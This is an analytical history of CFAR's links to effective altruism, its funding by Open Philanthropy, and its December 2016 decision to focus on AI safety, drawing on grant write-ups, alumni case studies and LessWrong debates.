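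Even a perfect control group would have allowed Keys to measure only the overall effect of attending, and not the effect of the classes themselves. He says that a participant might change because of a technique, a chance conversation, a new friend, later volunteering for CFAR, or simply the self-image of someone who has been to a rationality workshop, and that he meant to count all of these. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to spend $3,900 on a workshop, but it combines the explanations that a person studying how people came to work on AI safety would most need to separate.

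The study did not cover careers in that sense. Keys lists people's impact on the world among the things CFAR hoped to affect but did not focus on in the study. The survey asked how involved people were in the rationalist community, but Keys does not report the answers. According to its 2017 impact report, CFAR did not look systematically at what its alumni were doing until around mid-2016, and it then had to guess what they would have done without CFAR.

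## Effective altruists as participants, recruits and funders, 2012–2016

The evidence on CFAR's early ties to effective altruism comes mostly from individual life stories, fundraising material and one funder's written reasoning. Effective altruists attended workshops to become better at doing good, while participants with other interests learned about effective altruism and AI risk from instructors, other participants and alumni. The two groups overlapped, because many of those who became more involved through the workshops were already giving to charity or reading about rationality online.

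### Who came, and who paid

Effective altruists provided a significant share of workshop revenue between 2012 and 2020, Salamon recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?*, without giving a figure. They had heard that a workshop would somehow make them better effective altruists, and some may also have thought of CFAR as an effective altruist organisation that deserved support. They balked less at the $3,900 fee because they saw it as money spent on doing good. Someone who gives away a tenth of a $60,000 salary donates that much in about eight months, and skipping those donations would be worthwhile if the workshop made the rest of their career even slightly more useful. This argument is persuasive but hard to check. It also meant that CFAR did not have to show that a workshop paid for itself through higher earnings, which would have been difficult, since Keys found no change in participants' incomes.

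Some of the staff wanted effective altruists there for the same reason. Salamon admits that she judged guests largely by what they might do for the cause. She thought the guests most worth attention and a return invitation were those with the mathematical or programming ability to do good AI safety work, and those likely to donate to CFAR or an effective altruist organisation, help run the alumni community or spread its culture. This is direct evidence that Salamon's attention, at least, was not cause-neutral. But her recollection covers 2012 to 2020 as a whole, so it can't show whether she judged guests this way from the first workshops or started later.

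A professor who attended a workshop wrote in *Review and Thoughts on Current Version of CFAR Workshop* that CFAR gave free or discounted places to people its staff thought likely to improve the world. These were mainly people working on effective altruist causes, especially existential risk. The professor, who had donated to CFAR monthly for years, meant this as praise.

By 2016 the price of a CFAR programme depended partly on the cause it served. That spring CFAR invited effective altruists to apply for four free residential programmes intended to help with effective altruism or existential risk. Three were about AI, and the fourth was for school students. CFAR still charged for its ordinary workshop in May but offered some financial aid, "especially for EAs". The following year, according to Timelines Wiki, CFAR also ran a lighter workshop just before Effective Altruism Global, the movement's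 main conference.

### From giving money to changing jobs

*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) described alumni whose work related to existential risk and reported their guesses about what they would have done without CFAR. Four of the cases show how people moved into effective altruist work.

| Alumnus and first workshop | What they went on to do | Their best guess without CFAR |
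|---|---|---|
| Stefan Schubert, June 2014 | Researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism | Much the same path one or two years later, or a more traditional academic job |
| Eric Rogstad, June 2014 | Co-founder of Arbital, a website for discussing complex topics such as existential risk | A typical software job, with 10% of income going to GiveWell's recommended charities and MIRI |
| Stephanie Zolayvar, September 2014 | Engineer and designer at Arbital | Still in Seattle doing something like her old job at Google, unless another event had changed her path |
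| Peter McIntyre, January 2015 | Director of coaching at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers | Finishing medical school, then perhaps an effective altruist job after a two-year delay |

Most of these people were not newcomers. McIntyre was already keenly interested in effective altruism when he arrived, and Zolayvar was "earning to give", or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate. Rogstad expected that he would have been a regular donor in any case. Schubert, a postdoctoral researcher in London, had the least prior connection, but he had found the rationality community online about six months before his workshop. Zolayvar and Rogstad went from funding other people's work to doing the work themselves.

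The accounts also agree that the workshops influenced participants mainly through the people they met, with classes playing a small part. Zolayvar volunteered at several workshops after her own, and got to know people who worked directly on the problems. She began to think that she could do that too. Rogstad had regarded such work only as something it might be good to do, until he met a community of people doing it. At a later alumni workshop, he talked through why he didn't feel fully convinced by his own explicit picture of the future. McIntyre met organisers of Effective Altruism Global at his workshop and went on to run its Melbourne conference, where conversations persuaded him to take time off from medical school. Contacts he made while organising the conference led to three job offers. Schubert attributed his new sense of urgency largely to meeting guests who badly wanted to do good.

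Ben Hoffman, an alumnus who wrote about effective altruism and AI risk, tried to separate CFAR's influence from that of the people around it. He had attended a 2011 camp and later left a likely career of earning to give. He credited CFAR with roughly 20% of the changes in his thinking that led to his current work, and the wider rationality community with another 40%. Such influence can't be measured precisely, but the other accounts are consistent with the community having mattered more than CFAR itself.

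CFAR chose these people because of where they had ended up, and several hundred other alumni do not appear, so the cases can show how a workshop led to a career change but not how often. Schubert and McIntyre both guessed that CFAR might mainly have saved them a year or two. That is a smaller effect than turning them into effective altruists, though it could still matter a lot to a small field short of staff.

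### Summer camps for gifted students

SPARC, the summer programme for school students, reached people much earlier in life. From 2013 it ran for nearly two weeks each August. At the end of 2014, CFAR counted 90 SPARC students among its 550 alumni. Many of the students had placed highly among Americans in national or international mathematics competitions.

SPARC's teachers were part of the attraction. In 2016 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, managed the programme. Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in AI at Stanford, raised money from companies. Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, was by then a research fellow at MIRI, and Yan Zhang taught mathematics at Berkeley. All four worked on SPARC unpaid. Salamon, who also helped run it, drew a salary from CFAR.

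In May 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder of effective altruist causes, recommended $304,000 over two years for SPARC. The programme had cost about $90,000 in 2015. The grant would help pay for a full-time logistics manager, events for former students, travel and a cash reserve. Open Philanthropy hoped to widen the horizons of some exceptionally promising students, and was especially interested in the possibility that they would learn about effective altruism and AI risk. It also wanted to free the instructors from logistics, because it thought several of them had important work elsewhere.

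Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not yet tell whether SPARC had any such effect, because the programme was young and its students were still at school. It relied instead on its high opinion of the instructors and on conversations with people who knew the camp. That is decent evidence that SPARC was a good camp for clever teenagers, but little evidence of what they later chose to work on. It would take several years of university to find out whether a student would become an AI researcher, and olympiad medallists have plenty of other routes into the field.

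CFAR ran EuroSPARC, a European version of SPARC, in Oxford for eight days in July 2016. It planned for ten instructors and about twenty students from anywhere in the world, who would pay no fee and could get help with travel if they needed it. Open Philanthropy set aside $120,000 for this pilot, or about $6,000 per student, although the sum also covered the instructors' pay and travel, unexpected costs and some general support for CFAR. EuroSPARC later became the *European Summer Program on Rationality* (ESPR). Open Philanthropy supported that too in 2017, this time writing that it expected the camp to orient students towards problems it considered high-impact.

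Solid evidence of that effect was slow to appear. *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup* describes two to four months spent working out how to measure the camp's impact. It reports little existing evidence and considers how CFAR might run a randomised trial.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant

In July 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant to CFAR of $1,035,000 over two years, including the $120,000 for EuroSPARC. It said it was mainly interested in the workshops because they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It also noted that CFAR was particularly interested in bringing more talented people into work on AI risk, one of Open Philanthropy's own priorities. Some of the money would pay for workshops that introduced guests to effective altruism, CFAR's methods and the communities around both, in the hope that some guests would change their career plans.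 They might join an effective altruist organisation or a group working on global catastrophes, or do other worthwhile work as scientists or entrepreneurs.

Open Philanthropy was paying for something narrower than the cause-neutral teaching Galef and Smith had wanted, but broader than AI safety. CFAR already wanted to move in this direction, and had told donors at the end of 2014 that its next task was to build a programme that would better justify its claim to be an effective altruist project.

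CFAR planned to spend the grant roughly as follows:

| Purpose | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | None |
| Workshop scholarships | $100,000 | None |
| Half the pay and benefits of a new employee | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| Total | $627,500 | $407,500 |

About 70% of the money was for improving how CFAR ran. It would raise salaries, hire an executive assistant and an operations employee, outsource its accounting, and let senior staff spend less time selling workshops. The operations employee would also handle SPARC's logistics, and the SPARC grant would pay for half of the position. The scholarship fund would have covered about 25 full-price places, enough to fill one workshop.

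Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations to be "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees", and thought they had improved only a little in two years. The one possible exception was the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR had run to train potential AI safety researchers. CFAR's staff reviewed the text, including this criticism, before publication.

CFAR's 2015 winter fundraiser had gone badly and left it with very small reserves. Its basic running costs that year averaged about $40,000 a month, so the $360,000 a year for improvements equalled about three-quarters of those costs. Open Philanthropy thought other donors were unlikely to pay for improvements on this scale. It believed CFAR had useful values and some past success, and was betting that it was badly run partly because it was short of money.

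Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning, when AI safety needed more people who had it. It was very unsure how valuable such recruits would be. The worry was sensible, because CFAR's participants mostly heard of it through LessWrong or technology companies, and could be enthusiastic programmers without being machine learning researchers.

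For renewal after the first year, Open Philanthropy would check CFAR against milestones that CFAR had set for itself:

- publishing figures on its impact, especially on significant changes in alumni's career plans;
- improving its accounting and financial reports;
- sending quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to its board, and putting annual reviews and plans on its website;
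- raising money more effectively, for instance with a better donor database, closer contact with top donors and open house events.

If CFAR improved in these ways, Open Philanthropy would probably renew the grant and consider helping it expand. It might also renew the grant if CFAR missed the milestones but achieved something else that Open Philanthropy considered highly impactful.

None of the milestones required CFAR to show that its participants reasoned better. Open Philanthropy hoped that alumni would do very valuable work and give CFAR some credit for their decisions, planning or success. But it wanted CFAR to count the plan changes, and CFAR's staff very likely noticed this.

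Open Philanthropy planned to ask how many plan changes CFAR could document, how likely scholarship holders would have been to attend without the money, and whether groups working on AI risk had found new staff or donors through CFAR. The answers would be much better evidence of causation than testimonials. When it made another grant in 2018, Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement. It would judge the new grant mainly by whether CFAR could produce adequate evidence of better careers, which suggests that it still wanted more of this evidence.

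At the time of the 2016 decision, Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that CFAR was good at drawing people into valuable work. Its three examples were the founding of the Future of Life Institute, the success of the remittance company Wave, and the Summer Fellows Program, which seemed to have found researchers for MIRI. But by the time Open Philanthropy published its reasoning, it had finished evaluating MIRI and thought those hires much less valuable than it had first guessed.

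### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in March 2014, works to reduce existential risks, especially from AI. In January 2015 it brought leading AI researchers together with people working on AI safety at a conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. If CFAR was even partly responsible for this, it would be among the most consequential results of its workshops.

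Max Tegmark, one of FLI's five founders, told CFAR that it "was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute". He said that four of the founders were CFAR alumni, and that seeing so many talented, idealistic people had given him confidence that FLI could succeed. Tegmark had first-hand knowledge of FLI's founding, but he was not a disinterested party. FLI had recommended $111,757 in July 2015 for CFAR to run a workshop for promising AI students, and it was also helping to fund SPARC.

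By CFAR's own account, Victoria Krakovna, another founder, had read about rationality online but hadn't thought much about AI safety when she attended one of the 2011 camps. That autumn she moved to Boston for a doctorate, looked up people she had met at the camp, and soon became active in the city's rationality community. Conversations there helped persuade her to take AI risk seriously.

In 2013 Krakovna and several others started Citadel, a shared house modelled on similar ones in California and New York. Many of its residents were passionate about existential risk. Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had attended CFAR's March 2013 workshop, which Muehlhauser also attended. They got to know the Boston community that autumn, and Krakovna first met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited Citadel. The following year the house became a hub for FLI's volunteers, and Krakovna coordinated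 them.

CFAR therefore could have made a difference in several ways, some indirect. It probably did not introduce the senior founders to one another, since Tegmark, Tallinn and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had worked together on a conference in 2011, two years before the workshop. By 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk, but CFAR does not say whether they already wanted this before the March workshop.

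The case for CFAR's influence is stronger for the volunteers. Jim Babcock, who lived at Citadel, guessed that without CFAR the house would not have opened in 2013 and the Boston community would have been much less able to help FLI. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community, FLI would probably not have existed in the same form and the 2015 conference might not have happened. She thought some of the founders would most likely still have started another project to reduce existential risk.

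Babcock imagined a world without CFAR, while Krakovna imagined one without the inspiration and support of the whole rationality community, which already had monthly meetings in Boston in 2010. Her guess is therefore an upper limit on CFAR's share, which was probably a good deal smaller.

The testimony makes it likely that CFAR helped FLI start sooner and with more people. The founders and volunteers describe meeting people, and a conference that introduced the same people might have done as well. This does not show that anyone founded FLI because a class had improved their reasoning. Contacts also helped Krakovna's later career. She met the leaders of DeepMind, the AI company, at FLI's conference, and this eventually led to a job on its safety team. She also credited CFAR's way of thinking with helping her switch to a doctoral project that suited her better and finish at least a year sooner,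 so the training may have mattered too.

### Wave

Wave let migrants in North America send money to relatives in East Africa by mobile phone for a fee of about 3%, while traditional services charged around 10%. Although Wave had nothing to do with AI, Open Philanthropy included it because Lincoln Quirk, one of Wave's founders, had described CFAR as influential in the company's success.

Its source was Robert Wiblin's 2016 article for 80,000 Hours, *Doing good through for-profits*. In it, Quirk says that CFAR's material made him "far better at startups than I otherwise would have been". He says it helped him choose what to work on, notice when he was rationalising or avoiding something, ask for examples, listen to what people actually said, and manage his time and attention. Unlike the people around FLI, Quirk mainly describes skills, and they are recognisably the ones CFAR taught.

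They also fit the company's history. Quirk and his co-founder, Drew Durbin, had already built a dating app and products for texting, location sharing and video chat, none of which people really wanted. They chose the remittance business partly because it could help more people, and partly because the Kenyans they consulted were desperate to use it before it existed. CFAR tried to teach people to listen to customers and drop failing ideas, but this is also standard start-up advice, which Quirk and Durbin had presumably heard at Y Combinator, a training programme for start-ups.

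CFAR had less influence on Quirk's choice of career. People at CFAR and in the community around it encouraged him to become an entrepreneur, but he thought he would have done so anyway. The dates fit his account. Y Combinator's *Sendwave*, a profile of the remittance business under its later name, places the founders in the winter 2012 intake. At that point only the 2011 camps had taken place, and CFAR did not yet have its name.

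It isn't clear that CFAR introduced Quirk to effective altruism. In *We're Lincoln Quirk & Ben Kuhn from Wave, AMA!* (2020), he and Ben Kuhn, Wave's chief technology officer, say that they had both belonged to the effective altruism community since about 2011 and worked on Wave for that reason. In *Lincoln Quirk*, a later profile on the movement's website, Quirk traces his decision to build something for the world's poorest people to that community and to a gathering of about fifty people in an Oakland house in 2013. He doesn't mention CFAR there. The omission doesn't contradict his earlier praise, since a short profile leaves out many things, but it suggests that CFAR helped him without being a turning point.

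By 2015 the business handled most remittances from the United States to Kenya, and in August 2020 WorldRemit announced that it would buy the company for $500 million. How much credit CFAR deserves depends on how much Quirk actually improved, which neither he nor anyone else could measure.

Wave shows that the training could be useful outside AI, as Galef and Smith had intended. CFAR was proud of this range in late 2014, and its appeal to donors listed fourteen start-ups by alumni, including Wave. Open Philanthropy cited the company as an example of CFAR bringing people into high-impact work, but it is a weak example because Quirk was already an entrepreneur and an effective altruist. He is a better example of the customers Salamon remembers, who came to CFAR to get better at doing good.

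## The 2016 decision to put AI safety first

On 3 December 2016, five months after Open Philanthropy recommended its grant, CFAR announced on LessWrong that it would focus on people working on existential risk, and on AI safety in particular. Salamon, who replaced Galef as president that year according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, made the announcement. A new mission statement and a reply to critics followed within ten days. Meanwhile, LessWrong readers argued about whether an organisation can teach people to think for themselves while hoping they will reach a particular conclusion.

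### CFAR's stated aim at the start of the year

In January, Salamon had described CFAR's mission more broadly in *Why CFAR's Mission?* (2016), as improving the thinking of those "most likely to actually usefully impact the world", through whatever causes proved most important. When a reader suggested training politicians, she replied that CFAR looked for people who would do a lot of good if they thought well and whom it could easily help to think better. Students of science and technology tended to do well on both counts.

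Salamon used floor-sweeping to explain why clear thinking mattered more than goodwill or general competence. To get one floor swept, you hire someone who has swept floors before. For 250 floors, you want someone energetic who notices mistakes and gets faster. Sweeping 10^25 floors would take an entirely new method, not just skill at sweeping, and whoever found it would need accurate beliefs and a willingness to drop many wrong guesses. Salamon thought the world's most important problems were like this, and gave AI risk as her example.

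She also wrote that CFAR did not "propagandize for particular pre-set answers". But CFAR had just divided its staff into two teams, Core and Labs. Core would run and expand the workshops, while Labs would work with fewer people, mainly those who could affect existential risk. So part of CFAR already had something close to the December mission eleven months before Salamon announced it.

Readers wanted to know whether CFAR could deliver the better thinking it promised. Alyssa Vance wrote that if someone teaches bridge-building, you expect some of the students to build bridges eventually, and asked what CFAR's students had worked out about the world. Salamon listed small exercises, such as estimating how long you will spend commuting in the next year, but said there was "not much to point to as yet" on larger problems. A reader who had taken CFAR's training said that nearly everything useful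 in it had been about getting things done, and very little about forming true beliefs. Keys's follow-up study had found much the same. This gap was serious because the December decision depended on CFAR's ability to improve researchers' reasoning.

### The argument for AI safety

In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), Salamon wrote that CFAR had been trying to find a simple, clear mission. She hoped for a change like the one at the Singularity Institute, where she said Muehlhauser had replaced chaos with a structure that people could understand. Her argument for the new focus goes roughly like this:

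1. If anyone ever builds general AI, it will be an enormous event, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence*. Making it safe therefore matters more than almost anything else for humanity's future.
2. The main thing holding this work back is "our collective epistemology", meaning how well the people involved form beliefs together. A shortage of people who endorse the cause or act on it is a smaller problem.
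3. CFAR should therefore improve how people think, alone and in groups, among the small number of people tackling existential risk.

Salamon listed three kinds of people CFAR had been focusing on: AI researchers, graduate students and project managers who cared about AI safety; students and others in effective altruism who were choosing careers; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to study how good thinking works in such a confusing subject. She suspected that, per dollar spent, helping them would improve humanity's odds of survival more than helping anyone else would. She asked readers who might feel left out whether they would rather reason badly themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who reasons badly.

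The second step is the most important and the hardest to check. Open Philanthropy's interest in changing people's career plans makes sense if the field is short of people. Salamon thought the field lacked good judgement more than it lacked people. Yet one of her three groups included students who had not chosen a career, and a student who learned to reason better and then went into AI safety would also be a recruit. CFAR could therefore keep recruiting under the new focus, as long as it stopped treating the number of recruits as the main goal.

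A footnote explained that "we believe" referred to how CFAR would act as an organisation, and that individual staff could believe whatever the evidence led them to. That would be a sensible rule for an organisation that teaches reasoning, though it is harder for staff to follow when their employer has declared a view.

Readers disagreed about what Salamon had announced. After talking to visitors at an open house, she added a note that began "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety" and promised that CFAR would still support a wider community interested in rationality and, if funding allowed, run some exploratory workshops not designed around AI. In the later comments on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, one reader pointed out that the original post had never called AI safety a new focus, whereas the note called it the explicit aim. This reader would have been much happier with a CFAR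 that promoted good reasoning and had an AI project, even if its short-term activities looked very similar. Salamon agreed that the framing mattered and deleted the note. Another reader realised only during this exchange that they had misread the title as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety".

CFAR published its new mission statement a week after the announcement, but readers still found the mission unclear. The statement described training "a small number of people" in an unusually good position to help the world. Readers of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (2016), the LessWrong post that linked to it, complained of jargon such as "original seeing" and said that the page had no short statement of the mission. One asked for evidence that CFAR's participants were better placed to help than other equally intelligent people in rich countries. Another objected to an analogy about a driver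 who is unsure of the direction but gains nothing by slowing down, arguing that an organisation, unlike a driver, can try several roads at once.

On 16 December, Stephanie Zolayvar, the alumna who worked at Arbital, posted a claim that CFAR had revised its mission to focus partly on AI safety, so that Arbital's users could debate it (Zolayvar 2016, *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*). Salamon replied that she wanted a "wrong question" button. She described CFAR's purpose as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to put it.

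The phrase has a reasonable idea behind it, though it sounds contradictory. A mathematician who follows curiosity may find tools that an engineer with a deadline would have missed but can use later. Salamon made a similar point in her deleted note, writing that play helps people develop a full art of rationality. On that view, because CFAR cared about AI, it needed some activities with no obvious connection to AI. A participant could still fairly ask which aim CFAR would put first if the two conflicted.

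### Improving accuracy and spreading a message

Salamon contrasted "signal boosting", which means getting more people to hold your current opinion, with "Brier boosting". She wrote that CFAR was tempted to signal boost, like everyone else, but forced itself not to, because making AI safe was an unsolved research problem and nobody yet had "copyable opinions that will get us there". If the best current ideas are wrong or incomplete, getting more people to repeat them does not bring a solution closer.

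"Brier boosting" takes its name from the Brier score, which measures how accurate someone's predictions are. For each prediction, you take the difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and square it. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

Suppose two doctoral students disagree about whether advanced AI would resist being switched off. Someone who wanted to spread a message would give them the best arguments for one answer and count it as a success if both accepted it. Someone who wanted to improve their accuracy would help them find out what their disagreement depends on and how they might test it, and would count it as a success even if one of them concluded, for good reasons, that the danger was small.

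Mathematicians in the comments playfully criticised the name. Jonah Sinick pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting it would make people worse at predicting. He also noted that the score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance has a penalty of about 0.98, while a person who gave it one chance in a million has a penalty of almost exactly 1, even though the second prediction was far worse. Logarithmic scoring, which bases the penalty on the logarithm of the probability, makes the second penalty three times the first. The criticism was partly a joke at CFAR's expense, but the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million matters a great deal when the event is human extinction. CFAR co-founder Andrew Critch, who posted as Academian, supported the new focus "whole-heartedly" but also disliked the name,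 which Salamon said was just a pun.

Vance questioned whether accuracy was the right target. She thought people around CFAR had too few ideas, and described a friend who had proposed founding a country in Antarctica by melting the ice with nuclear power plants. The plan was bad, but about six months later the friend had come up with a profitable business. Another commenter added that people on LessWrong were often so hard on bad ideas that it was embarrassing to suggest any. If Vance was right, training people to be more careful about what they believed might do harm, because people need to be willing to propose foolish ideas in a field that has no solution.

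Accuracy and message also become harder to tell apart once an organisation has publicly chosen a cause. One supporter thought that CFAR would show how much it cared about AI safety by giving up neutrality, and so encourage others to take the cause more seriously. That may well be true, but it is an argument for signal boosting rather than for accuracy.

### What CFAR promised to keep

In her reply to critics, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), dated 12 December, Salamon separated the things people wanted from cause neutrality into those CFAR could still offer and those it could not. She made three promises:

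- CFAR would give students all the information that they would want from their own point of view, even if CFAR thought some of it misleading or likely to lead them to the "wrong" conclusion.
- It would try to introduce them to skilled thinkers whom they would want to meet, whatever those thinkers believed, and let the students' own values and arguments develop freely.
- It would treat students as they would wish, given the values they arrived with, and do nothing that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

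A reader illustrated the first promise with the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat about a government policy. The social democrat would be tempted to mention only the evidence for her own side. Salamon was promising that CFAR would pass on everything relevant, or even look for evidence that the libertarian would find credible.

CFAR would not promise to promote all uses of rationality equally or to aim its workshops evenly at all kinds of people. Salamon said it was too small to do so without spreading itself too thin. One commenter who doubted the new focus agreed that staff should not pretend to have no views, but thought CFAR should take a position only where it needed one.

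The promise about hidden methods is the most useful, because outsiders can check CFAR's methods against it. Goal factoring easily meets the standard, since it works just as well on someone who knows why CFAR teaches it. Salamon's habit of judging guests by what they might do for the cause fits it less well, because a guest who knew about it might have been more guarded over dinner or wondered why an instructor was being so friendly.

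### Objections and replies

Several people told Salamon that they considered AI safety incredibly important and therefore wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral, because an open focus on AI would put off more varied participants. One participant's account supported this concern. They had enjoyed the May 2016 workshop, and wrote that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be". They were sceptical of MIRI's work and dreaded being taken for one of "the basilisk people", after a notorious LessWrong thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who did not help to create it. Another reader described how CFAR drew people to the Bay Area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk", and expected that to become harder.

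One reply was that a smaller audience would be fine, and perhaps better, if those who still came were more relevant to AI safety. Salamon's promises suggest a different answer, that staying neutral to attract people wary of AI would work less well once they found out. The objection makes good sense as recruitment advice, but it defends neutrality as a way to hide CFAR's aims. Some readers who cared little for the cause valued the candour. One wrote that they did not think AI safety was important and disliked CFAR's goals, but was glad that CFAR was now explicit about them.

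The fullest criticism in the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 camps. The lawyer argued that cause neutrality protected CFAR's methods. If CFAR officially held that AI mattered most, and its staff worked and socialised mainly with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to discover and teach only ways of reasoning that supported this view. They would also miss techniques that only people with other kinds of minds would think of.

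Another commenter said that this listed drawbacks without weighing them against the benefits. The lawyer replied that CFAR already seemed to spend about half its effort on AI, so specialising fully might mean running four AI seminars a quarter instead of two, but losing everything it could learn from other people. The lawyer thought that going from half to full specialisation would make AI risk worse. The other commenter answered that the main benefit was coordination, which an apparently neutral CFAR could not offer, because people can rely on one another's plans more easily when everyone in a group knows that everyone else is committed to AI safety.

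This is a benefit, but it makes the lawyer's worry more serious. In a group where everyone counts on everyone else's commitment, a person who begins to doubt the cause has more to lose by admitting it. To guard against this, Salamon promised to introduce students to other views, but she did not propose that anyone outside the group check whether CFAR was keeping that promise.

The lawyer also doubted that CFAR would ever know whether its methods worked. Anyone can look up the temperature to check progress on global warming, and someone who has spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a single warhead knows that it is going badly. With AI risk, only technical experts could judge progress, and the lawyer asked how many of them would still be able to tell CFAR that it was failing if CFAR had trained them. One reply was that some problems are important enough to work on without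 good feedback. Another reply cited Elon Musk's $10 million for AI safety research, which followed the Future of Life Institute's conference.

Salamon had claimed in *Why CFAR's Mission?* that the focus made progress easier to measure, because it was simpler to see whether the MIRI Summer Fellows Program had boosted AI safety research than whether a workshop had good effects on the world in general. Both sides were right, because they meant different things. CFAR could count new researchers and their papers, but it could not tell from those counts whether the danger had fallen or whether a particular technique had helped. An organisation in that position can easily start to treat recruits as the measure of success, which is roughly what Salamon's argument warned against.

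Another commenter asked whether AI experts needed the training at all, since they must already have used their intelligence well to become experts. Someone who knew a lot of mathematics replied that they had learned it through ability and pushy teachers, with hardly any thought about their own thinking. The same person suspected that some AI researchers dismissed safety because they could not bear to think their work was dangerous. The sceptic answered that AI safety researchers might exaggerate the danger because otherwise they would be nobodies working on a non-problem. Good training in reasoning should help people notice both mistakes, and CFAR would have had to welcome that when the mistake was exaggerating the danger.

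Another commenter cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take, to show that even experts need help with their own reasoning. Kahneman once led a team writing a textbook on judgement and decision-making, which they guessed would take about two years. A colleague then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on, and the book took eight. The sceptic asked why CFAR's students should be expected to avoid an error that Kahneman had studied and still made. Another reader said that knowing about an error might make people somewhat less prone to it without making them immune. That is plausible, but CFAR had no data showing that its students had improved even that much.

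Many of the doubters would have preferred two organisations. A reader called orthonormal hoped that someone would take over the workshops for the general public if CFAR dropped them. The commenter who had criticised Salamon's note suggested leaving CFAR as it was and setting up a new organisation for AI, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. This commenter thought the general organisation should keep the CFAR name and that a split would be easier now than later. Salamon guessed that there was not enough money or "staff firepower" for a good second organisation. She said Galef's project to help effective altruists and others talk through their disagreements would be a small spin-off called Convergence, which would take no position on AI but would operate under CFAR for the time being.

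On Arbital, Timothy Chu was less worried about the danger to CFAR's name. He argued that if the AI focus turned out to be toxic, the same people could start again under a different name, and others might not remember or care who they were. This would have been practical, but it is hard to reconcile with the openness Salamon was promising.

At least two donors objected to the new focus. The lawyer said they would probably stop making "modest annual donations". One commenter had told the lawyer that anyone who wanted a neutral organisation could found one, and that CFAR would probably help. Another donor had already stopped giving because they had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes. They now refused to give it "even 1 cent", but offered to fund a cause-neutral institute more generously than they had funded CFAR. A third said they would keep donating. These donors described themselves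 as small, and CFAR had just secured Open Philanthropy's grant, so the change was unlikely to hurt its finances much.

### Salamon's admission

In a footnote to the 12 December reply, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances". The worst concerned Smith and Galef, who had joined CFAR in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation. She said most such failures of integrity come from poor planning, not "strategic deviousness", as when someone tells a friend a project will be done by Tuesday and then does not do it. She thought her own mistakes were mostly of this kind, and she expected to do better now that the mission was simpler.

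Salamon's admission deserves weight because she made it publicly and against her own interest. Her explanation is less convincing, because someone who misses a deadline usually meant to meet it, whereas she had her own aim from the start and acted on it. She later recalled that the 2012 camps had included a class or two on AI safety, which CFAR then dropped from its official programme. AI remained a substantial motive for her, though she thought it was not one for Galef and some of the others. She said this motive showed in her efforts to keep control of the organisation, her choice of whom to admit, and her wish to teach probability theory, which she thought people needed to follow the case for AI risk.

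None of this proves that Salamon set out to deceive her co-founders. People often avoid an awkward conversation for years because the work is going well enough without it, and at least one sympathetic reader allowed that she may have been manoeuvring half-consciously. But Smith and Galef spent years building an organisation while one of its leaders quietly steered it towards a different purpose, and poor planning only partly explains that.

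### How much changed in practice

When orthonormal asked about the public workshops, Salamon answered in the comments on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that they would continue "at least for now", with less direct attention but probably about as much development time as before. Her reasons were that an independent community of people doing varied things improved the art of rationality and kept it honest, and that CFAR still needed the fees to cover part of its running costs. CFAR therefore still depended on customers who came for general-purpose training, even though it had dropped neutrality as a mission.

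CFAR went on selling workshop places to people with varied interests until the pandemic. Salamon later said that the mainline classes still had no explicit AI content even after CFAR began running separate AI programmes in about 2015. The AI programmes also continued. MIRI (2017) reported in its March newsletter that it had attended a CFAR retreat on AI safety strategy. CFAR had held such an event before, since a reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* asked the previous December how an earlier "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy" had gone.

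MIRI had seen CFAR as part of its own plans for even longer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said in October 2013 that MIRI should hold research workshops and "factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible". He was speaking for MIRI, not CFAR, but Salamon had very likely heard the idea.

The clearest change in December 2016 was therefore in what CFAR told the public, since its specialised work on AI was already under way and its ordinary workshops continued. People deciding whether to donate or attend a workshop could now find out that CFAR's leaders put AI safety first. The public statement also gave the Labs team a justification for choosing participants by their relevance to existential risk.

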